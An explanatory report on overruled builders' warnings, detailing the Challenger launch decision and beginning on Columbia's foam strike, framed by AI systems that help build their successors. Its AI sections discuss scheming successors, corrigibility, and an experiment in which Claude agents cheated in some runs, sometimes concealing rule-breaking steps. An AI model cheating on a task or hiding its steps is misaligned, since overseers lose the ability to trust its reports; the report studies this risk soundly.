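# When Builders' Warnings Are Overruled: Challenger, Columbia, the 737 MAX, the Atomic Bomb, and AI That Helps Build AI

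## What is an overruled builder's warning, and why does it matter for AI that helps build AI?

A builder is someone who does the technical work on a technology but does not decide whether it goes ahead. Most builders are engineers or scientists, and lately some are AI systems. A builder's warning is a statement by a builder that the technology is dangerous, and it is overruled if the project then proceeds unchanged. An overruled warning can be right or wrong. Builders sometimes warn of dangers that never arrive, and a manager who goes ahead despite a mistaken warning has made a good decision.

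Four cases are unusually well documented. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven. In January 2003 NASA engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle Columbia's wing, which insulating foam had struck during launch. Managers did not obtain them, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven aboard. Boeing engineers working on the 737 MAX airliner questioned flight software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The aircraft entered service with that software, and two crashes killed 346 people. In the summer of 1945 scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, appealed against using it on Japan without warning, weeks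 before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

NASA and Boeing were under schedule pressure, the harm an organisation faces if it misses a date it has promised or needs to meet. The American government in 1945 was under strategic pressure, the fear that a rival or an enemy will gain if the project slows. Boeing was also under some strategic pressure because Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft.

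### How a warning fails

Sometimes a person with authority hears a builder's warning, weighs it and rejects it. Sometimes the warning never reaches the person who decides, because a supervisor thinks it too weak to pass on or it ends up in an office with a different job. And sometimes the builder softens or drops the warning, because she accepts a reassurance she only half believes or concludes that another objection would hurt her standing and change nothing. A single episode can contain several of these failures. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' case against launching Challenger and rejected it, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never learned that the engineers had objected.

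Overruled, blocked and dropped warnings look the same from outside because the project proceeds in each case. They need different fixes, though. A better reporting line helps a blocked warning reach the decision-maker, but does nothing for one the decision-maker has already read. Dropped warnings are also the hardest to count, because an inquiry can't find a memo that the builder decided not to write.

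Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger launch, named two processes that can cause a warning to fail even when nobody behaves badly. In structural secrecy, the division of labour and reporting lines keep danger signs from decision-makers, although nobody hides them. In normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own standards because nothing bad has come of it yet. A builder in such an organisation may sincerely drop a warning because the anomaly has come to seem ordinary.

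Much also depends on two arrangements in place before anyone gives a warning. The first is the burden of proof, which determines whether someone must show that a system is safe before it proceeds or that it is unsafe before it stops. When the data are patchy, an organisation will wait if it requires proof of safety and go ahead if it requires proof of danger. The second is stopping authority, the recognised power to halt a project, held by someone the project's managers cannot overrule.

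### Danger in failure and danger in success

The engineers at Thiokol, NASA and Boeing worried that part of the machine would fail or already had. In principle, somebody can check such a warning by chilling the seal, photographing the wing, or feeding the software a false reading. Builders and managers also both want a vehicle that flies, so they are arguing about facts and odds.

The atomic scientists warned, in effect, that the bomb was dangerous because it would work. They feared what it would do to the people under it and to relations between states afterwards, and no experiment could settle whether they were right. The successful test in July 1945 made their fears more credible, but it also made the bomb more attractive to those who meant to use it. The scientists were also speaking outside their recognised expertise, since physics does not cover how governments behave.

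AI prompts warnings of both kinds, and a third kind that combines them. A builder might warn that a new model is unreliable, or that it is so good at breaking into computer networks that releasing it would do harm. She might also warn that the model is highly capable and is pursuing something other than what its developer intends. That is a failure, but it can look like success to the developer because the model passes the tests and does the work, and customers want it.

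### AI systems as builders

AI alignment is the field concerned with that hybrid case. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a deliberately narrow definition: an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called this property intent alignment.

The definition covers motive but not competence. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries her hardest. If she buys her employer apples because she believes he likes them, when he would rather have oranges, she is aligned but mistaken. An intent-aligned AI can likewise misread an instruction or miss a harmful side effect. Christiano's list of possible errors also includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

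That error matters because AI systems now work on their own replacements. In this report, a predecessor is an AI system that does research or engineering on a later one, its successor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of how far this has gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

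By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports a cruder figure from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The 26% is more informative because lines of code are a poor guide to who directs the work. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research in one sample week in July, and about 12% of the part that AI systems drove themselves.

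These are a company's figures about itself, and the outside confirmation is incomplete. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and it found human researchers still in control of the process. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic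 co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

OpenAI has been less specific about shares. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* links a change in the pace of progress to AI's increasing contribution to its own development. The company aims to have an AI system that can do research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

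### The basin of attraction

If AI systems build AI systems, small flaws might compound from one generation to the next. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the flaws could instead shrink if the systems are corrigible. He uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

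An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, and later generations may drift further. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own copy of them is imperfect. It needs only a rough idea of the overseer to know that the overseer would want that copy improved. So it tries to give its successor a more accurate copy, and the successor, now better aligned than its parent, does the same for the next generation.

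Christiano called the result a basin of attraction, a mathematical term for the set of starting points from which a changing system settles into the same state. Developers would not need to achieve perfect alignment on the first attempt, only to get close enough. He contrasted walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, with walking along the bottom of a ravine.

He cautioned that this picture is a simplification. Some small changes to an AI's design surely would tip it off the beam, he wrote, so the task is to restrict the likely successors to the part of the landscape that resembles a ravine. He also granted that learning corrigibility from training does not protect a system against failures of reliability.

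The most direct published attack is *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay accepts that the basin is an intuitive idea, a small extension of how engineers improve anything: they build a bad version, watch it break, understand why, and fix it. But it objects that this process depends on visible problems and will run out of them.

The essay gives the example of a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, which are the easy problems to fix. To account for the differences between lake and ocean, the builder estimates by calculation the worst stress that waves can produce and tests each component against it. AI developers have no equivalent calculation. They can train a system against a bad behaviour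 until it disappears, without knowing whether they removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. The equivalent of the storm comes when an AI has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

On this view, a corrigible predecessor would help less than Christiano hopes, because it is also guessing about future conditions. The author concludes that the iterative route is "near guaranteed to fail", based on a rough personal estimate of how many hidden flaws could survive testing, but concedes that deliberately looking for flaws may inflate the count. One reader asked why there should be no middle ground, in which the AI runs into a problem as conditions change and flags it. The author agreed that some changes might be gradual enough for that, but expected most to be abrupt. This matters for warnings because a system can report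 a change in its aims only if the change is slow enough to give it time.

A predecessor can also be honest and watchful and still miss a problem, in which case there is no warning to overrule. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which Agent N and human researchers together estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2, and so on. They argue that this plan could fail even without sabotage. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors collect where those judges are least likely to notice them. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten reassuring results from them may be little more evidence than one.

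Early experiments fit both camps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods reduced every fault and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen. In a rehearsal of the predecessor's job, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly the same alignment scores as the released model. However, existing benchmarks already measure all ten faults, so testing for them is like the lake tests in the cargo-ship example. The team also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by concealing a step that broke the rules.

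### Who decides after the warning

Suppose Christiano is right, and a roughly intent-aligned predecessor examines its successor. It finds signs that the successor behaves well under observation but might not elsewhere, and it tells the developer. It has now done its part in the basin argument. The developer must choose whether to delay or continue training, and the definition of intent alignment gives the predecessor no part in that choice. If the developer orders the training to continue, a system that tries to do what its developer wants will presumably comply, perhaps after making its case again.

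The basin argument therefore depends on a premise about the overseer as well as one about the AI. Christiano's overseer would prefer the AI's approximation of its preferences to get better, and so would nearly any developer, other things being equal. A capability-first developer, one that puts a more capable system ahead of safety work when the two conflict, also wants better alignment, but it wants the next model more. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* concedes that "what H wants" is an even murkier notion than "trying". That matters here because the predecessor has to work out which of the developer's two wants it is serving.

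Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that each version of Claude helps build the next and that this strengthens its leading position, Rai reported. In the same filing, Anthropic called AI building AI a considerable safety risk, but said it believes its investment in safety will let it manage that risk. Anthropic would therefore already be under pressure to continue when a warning arrived, though this isn't evidence that it would overrule one.

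*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* still leaves one way for things to go well. The hope is that, at some stage, the engineers or their AI agents will realise that they cannot find and fix problems nearly well enough, and will push for a pause and for research into systems that people can understand. That push would be a builder's warning, and its effect would depend on whether anyone with the authority to stop the work took it up.

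## Why was Challenger launched against the engineers' advice?

Challenger broke apart because a joint in its right-hand booster let hot gas escape, and engineers had been writing memos about that type of joint since 1977. The fullest account is the report and hearings published in 1986 by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission. The main participants from both NASA and Morton Thiokol testified, and they disagreed on several points.

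### How the joint was meant to seal

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders packed with solid fuel. Where two cylinders met, a tongue around the edge of one (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel around the edge of the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint, one behind the other. Asbestos-filled putty lay between the rings and the burning fuel.

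At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push on the putty, which would compress the air trapped in front of the primary ring. The air would push the ring across its groove and squeeze it into the narrow gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

Pressure inside the motor bent the tang and clevis away from each other, widening the gap during the first fraction of a second after ignition, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close the joint more tightly. Engineers called this joint rotation. A ring had to seat itself before the gap grew too wide, while any gas that got through the putty eroded the rubber. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described it to the Commission as a race between eroding and sealing. Thiokol estimated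 in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal if it was needed within 170 milliseconds of ignition. Its chance of sealing fell over the next 160 milliseconds and was slight after that.

Cold made the rings slower to seal. Boisjoly compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to pushing a brick into a crack, while a warm ring would behave like a sponge. Cold also shrank the ring slightly and thickened the grease around it. In any weather, the primary ring started on the wrong side of its groove, because technicians checked each joint for leaks by blowing air between the two rings. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director of the booster motor project, told the Commission that the ring then had to move 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch before it could seal.

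In early 1985, Thiokol tested how temperature affected the O-rings. Its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, several times longer than the ignition phase lasts. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The test left out gas pressure, which helps push a ring into place in a real motor, so it didn't prove that a cold joint would leak. But it was strong evidence against relying on the secondary ring, which has no pressure behind it until the primary has failed.

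### The record from 1977 to 1986

The first warnings came from NASA's own engineers, and Thiokol resisted them. In a 1977 strength test, Thiokol pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure, and the joint opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. The company reported the result but did not expect it to cause significant problems, and scheduled no tests to check. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

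Ray also wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to a superior in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, Ray warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, he reported that the secondary ring could come away from the metal altogether. A copy went to George Hardy, then manager of the booster project, who later took part in the argument the night before the launch. The Commission found no reply to Miller from his superior, and apparently neither memo reached Thiokol.

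In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its label for a part that has a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. According to the entry, nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right, and in December they removed the R, officially recognizing that the loss of one ring could mean the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

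NASA's rules did not allow such a part without a waiver, and headquarters signed one in March 1983. The written justification relied on the Titan rocket, which had flown reliably with a single O-ring in a similar joint. But Titan's insulation, unlike the shuttle's, fitted tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off the ring.

The new label changed few minds. Lawrence Mulloy, who took over the booster project in November 1982, and Hardy both still believed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. The official entry contains no such qualification. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

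The boosters parachuted into the sea after each launch and came back for reuse, so engineers could inspect the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring in one of the joints between cylinders, called field joints. They never found worse erosion on a primary ring in a field joint. The readiness review for the next flight did not mention the damage.

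Damage became common in 1984, after NASA raised the air pressure used in the leak check. The higher pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition jets of hot gas came through the holes onto the rubber seals. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage at a field joint, but more than half the flights after the change did. When a member of the Commission asked Mulloy whether it had concerned him that the leak check might be causing his main problem, he said it had.

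To decide how much erosion was tolerable, Thiokol and Marshall calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed. In March 1984 headquarters approved the next flight on the basis of that margin of about 5%. A ring with 0.125 inch cut away also sealed in a test, and managers later cited that figure as proof of a wide margin.

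Two flights in 1985 should have cast doubt on this reasoning. The first took off on 24 January with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. At one field joint, the grease between the rings was jet black around nearly a third of the circumference, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this leakage of hot gas past the primary ring, known as blow-by, more likely, and rated the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's project office received an 18-page briefing on the subject, but headquarters got only one chart, which did not mention temperature.

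On the other flight, launched in April, a primary ring at the joint between a motor and its nozzle never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly double the supposed maximum. The secondary ring eroded too, but it held. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, he should have suspected it for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that the leak check on that nozzle had been too weak to reveal a bad ring, and that NASA had since strengthened the check.

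Marshall responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint, which blocked further flights until someone either solved the problem or gave reasons for accepting it. But Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. He testified that he waived it for Challenger too, though the Commission found no record of that. The officials above Marshall who approved launches did not know that the constraint existed.

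On 31 July, Boisjoly sent Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces as *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*. He wanted management to be "fully aware of the seriousness" of the erosion, and he called the policy of flying without fear of failure a mistake. He wrote that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, whether it held would be "a jump ball", and the result could be the loss of human life. He asked for a team dedicated to fixing the seal, but he did not ask Thiokol to stop the flights.

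Lund announced the requested team on 20 August, the day after Thiokol and Marshall managers had briefed NASA headquarters on the history of the erosion. The managers called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that headquarters should have ordered a fix before the next flight based on that history alone.

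Thiokol gave the team little support. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report to McDonald on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal, and told others on the team so. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced the concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

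In December Marshall wanted old items cleared from its problem-tracking system. Brian Russell, a member of the seal team, recommended closing the O-ring problem although nobody had solved it. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." McDonald forwarded the request to NASA. Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it, nothing prompted anyone at the readiness reviews to bring up the launch constraint.

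### The evening of 27 January

High winds forced NASA to postpone the launch on Monday 27 January, and the forecast for Tuesday morning was extremely cold for Florida. When NASA asked its contractors soon after midday whether they saw any obstacle to launching the next day, nobody mentioned the booster seals. Ebeling heard the forecast that afternoon and called the seal engineers together in Utah. He then telephoned McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center for the launch. McDonald told him that the predicted temperature was 26°F (−3°C) at 9:38 the next morning, the planned launch time. He asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature, and said that this should be an engineering decision, not one for the programme's managers.

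At about 5:15 pm McDonald told Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, about the engineers' concern. In the first teleconference, at 5:45 pm, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as advice to delay. He told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and urged him to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz did not alert Aldrich, and testified that he had heard only questions that needed looking into.

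The main teleconference began at 8:45 pm, and the Commission lists 34 participants at Thiokol's plant in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy. Thiokol faxed its charts, some of them handwritten, and the last ones arrived after the discussion had started. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rings seal more slowly, but when someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get better data since October. Another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered a much wider arc. Neither side had compared damage with temperature across every flight, including those with no damage. That comparison would have made the case against launching in the cold look far stronger.

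Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The number was easy to attack because it was only the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and nobody had calculated it as a limit.

Mulloy turned to Joseph Kilminster, the vice president who gave him Thiokol's official position, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning, arguing that their data did not change the existing justification for flying with one reliable ring. Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Reinartz said he had understood that the motor was qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F.

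Several people remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He accepted that he might have used some of those words, and said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. A 53°F minimum for every flight would have ruled out many winter mornings, but the wait for Challenger would have been short. Cecil Houston remarked during the call that mornings would be in the fifties by about Thursday.

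At about 10:30 pm Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol's people in Utah muted their line for half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, began by saying that a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, another seal engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers but gave up when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot, and he too gave up. He testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

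The Commission describes what followed as a final review by four managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins. It doesn't mention a vote, although popular accounts do. The managers reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing far more rubber than any field joint had yet lost, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not. The first argument didn't address the engineers' doubt that a cold ring would seat itself in time, because the cutting test showed only how much damage a ring could survive. The second relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982.

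While the line was muted, McDonald argued with the NASA managers at Kennedy. He said he could not see how NASA could accept a launch at 26°F if the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be about 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool even after hours in air far below zero. He also suggested launching in the late afternoon, when the air would be nearly 50°F, but NASA had already ruled that out because of conditions at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

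At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out a new recommendation. He said that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later told the Commission that he had already done all he could, and that management had every right to hear an engineer's views and then decide.

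The best-known episode of the night is McDonald's refusal to sign the launch recommendation. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, maintained afterwards that NASA had wanted his signature and he had declined. Mulloy testified that he knew of no such request and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. No one disputes that Kilminster signed this one in Utah and faxed it, and that McDonald collected it from the machine. McDonald also kept arguing for delay and warned that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

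McDonald's position had not been clear to everyone earlier in the evening. Just before the caucus, he had pointed out that the leak check leaves the secondary ring on the right side of its groove, and Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald called it "a good news-bad news comment", since the cold would still make the primary ring perform worse. He told the Commission that he had never said he opposed the launch before the caucus.

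### What the launch officials did not know

NASA divided authority over the shuttle into levels. Projects such as the boosters were Level III, Aldrich's programme office in Houston was Level II, and headquarters in Washington was Level I. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that a storm had driven off the recovery ships, so NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the seals, and Aldrich decided to go ahead.

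| Official | Role | What he knew of Thiokol's objection before lift-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster project manager, Marshall | Heard the whole teleconference |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Heard it, and chose not to tell Aldrich |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Heard at about 7 pm on 27 January that Thiokol had raised a concern, and at 5 am that it had been settled |
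| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing |
| James Thomas | Launch director, Kennedy | Nothing |
| Richard Smith | Director of Kennedy | Nothing |

The Commission concluded that these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. After the accident, which killed seven people, Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' advice, and Lucas said that he would have objected if he had known how many of them opposed the flight.

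Aldrich did hear doubts that morning from one contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell feared that pieces would strike the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA knew the company thought launching was unsafe. At the 9 am meeting, they told Aldrich only that Rockwell could not assure him it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Commission agreed that Rockwell's message had been ambiguous, but called the decision to launch questionable. It found that ice played no part in the accident. Thiokol's original advice would have been harder to discount, because Thiokol had opposed the launch outright and given a minimum temperature. The Commission was probably right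 that this advice would have stopped the launch, but that is less certain than its report suggests.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 am with its O-rings at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

### How the burden of proof changed sides

Before a normal launch, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to do this for Marshall, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company could not prove it. He said he should have noticed the change at the time, but recognised it only some days later. Boisjoly had felt it during the call. A colleague described the meeting to him as one where the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

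The engineers could never have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that most of the seals on the cold flight had not failed, so any proof that cold seals fail would have been false. The engineers could show only that the risk was growing and that nobody knew how fast.

Marshall's managers had always questioned Thiokol closely. They had treated gaps in its data as a reason to wait when it recommended flying, but now that it recommended waiting, they treated the same kind of gap as a reason to fly. Nobody on the call announced this change in the rules, and the managers may not have noticed it. NASA handled the ice on the launch pad in the same way. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, said that NASA normally asked the company to prove that a launch was safe. This time he could not, and NASA launched anyway.

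### Schedule and contract pressure

The schedule pressure during the call is well documented. Mulloy acknowledged the substance of his remark about April, and McDonald recalled other NASA comments about whether the shuttle could ever fly 24 times a year from California if 53°F became the minimum launch temperature. Boisjoly felt his managers were under great pressure to launch, and when asked where it came from, he cited what NASA's people had said on the call.

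It is less certain that commercial pressure played a part. Thiokol made the booster motors under a contract that NASA estimated at $800 million when awarding it in 1973. NASA chose Thiokol mainly because it made the lowest bid, although NASA's evaluators ranked the company last of four on design and development. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the seals. McDonald mentioned in passing that he had spent part of the week before the launch at Marshall negotiating a further contract.

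The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is a reasonable inference, but the managers called the reversal a judgement about engineering facts. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking. He thought engineers further down were more likely to react to such comments.

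Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped Challenger that night by refusing to change its recommendation. The engineers wanted to do that, but the decision belonged to Thiokol's managers, who answered to NASA, the customer questioning them.

### The managers' defence

Hardy described the teleconference as thorough and professional. He said that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking and that the argument was no different from many he had heard before other launches. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. He said that Thiokol itself had asked for the caucus and that he had not known what anyone said in it. Thiokol had then recommended launching, and nobody had dissented when Reinartz asked.

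Mulloy also maintained that nobody had broken a rule. NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature, so in his view the launch needed no waiver, and the question belonged to Level III, which had settled it. He also cited two cold-gas tests at 30°F and a motor that engineers had fired at 40°F without trouble.

These tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. When Ride asked, Mulloy confirmed that the cold-gas tests had not used a real joint. The night before the launch, McDonald had objected that the test motors sat in a building heated to about 70°F until about six hours before firing, and that technicians filled holes in the motors' putty before the tests, which they could not do on the launch pad.

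The Marshall managers' best point is that Thiokol, the contractor, withdrew its objection before the launch, and that Hardy and Mulloy could not hear what its engineers said while the line was muted. But the two men had already heard those engineers argue against the launch for nearly two hours, and Thiokol had no new tests of a cold joint to explain its reversal. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not told the officials above him. Kutyna said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Reinartz and Lucas.

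## Why did nobody photograph Columbia's damaged wing?

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle to a fault it had seen on earlier flights. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 81.7 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing through the damage and melted its aluminium structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing. The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which 13 board members and more than 120 staff produced over nearly seven months.

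While Columbia was still in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated from launch film that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches (51 by 41 by 15 cm) and struck at about 511 miles per hour (820 km/h). The Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. It placed the impact on the lower half of panel 8, on the front edge of the wing. The front-edge panels were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, while brittle tiles covered most of the wing's underside. The difference mattered because the expert who assured managers that the foam was harmless knew about tiles, not panels.

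### How foam became a maintenance problem

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen so cold that, without insulation, ice would have built up on the outside and broken off during launch. NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew, so the designers gave the shuttle's heat shield almost no tolerance for impacts. A thumbnail pressed lightly into some parts of it leaves a mark. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

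Debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents in the tiles. Technicians repaired the dents between flights, and NASA's staff came to see foam as a routine "turnaround" issue. They also blurred the distinction between two official labels. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA had decided to tolerate, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or the vehicle. After a large piece of foam came off in 1992, one NASA office labeled it an accepted risk and another labeled it no safety-of-flight issue.

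That piece came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam that workers shaped by hand where the tank joined the front of the orbiter. The Board found that foam had broken off this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. NASA discovered two of those losses only after the Board asked it to search its old film.

Debris had come close to destroying a shuttle before. In December 1988 insulation from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis, made 707 dents and knocked off a tile. The commander, Hoot Gibson, told the Board that hot gas might have burned through the hull if the missing tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. On the second day of that flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, and the crew could not see panel 8 from inside, so they would have needed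 a spacewalk to inspect it.

### STS-112 and the Node 2 date

The left ramp shed foam again on 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112. A piece of about 240 cubic inches (4 litres) hit one of the boosters and gouged its insulation to a depth of 3 inches. NASA's film analysts recommended recording the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had recorded every earlier bipod loss it knew about this way. This time a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, only assigned the tank's managers to find the cause and propose a fix. Their deadline fell after the next launch, and it was later moved past Columbia's flight.

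At the readiness review for that next launch, STS-113, the tank's project manager argued that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed, though NASA had changed it. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's top safety official, challenged the reasoning, and the managers relabelled foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They then approved the launch without changing the tank. The foam loss on STS-112 does not appear in the documents from Columbia's readiness review.

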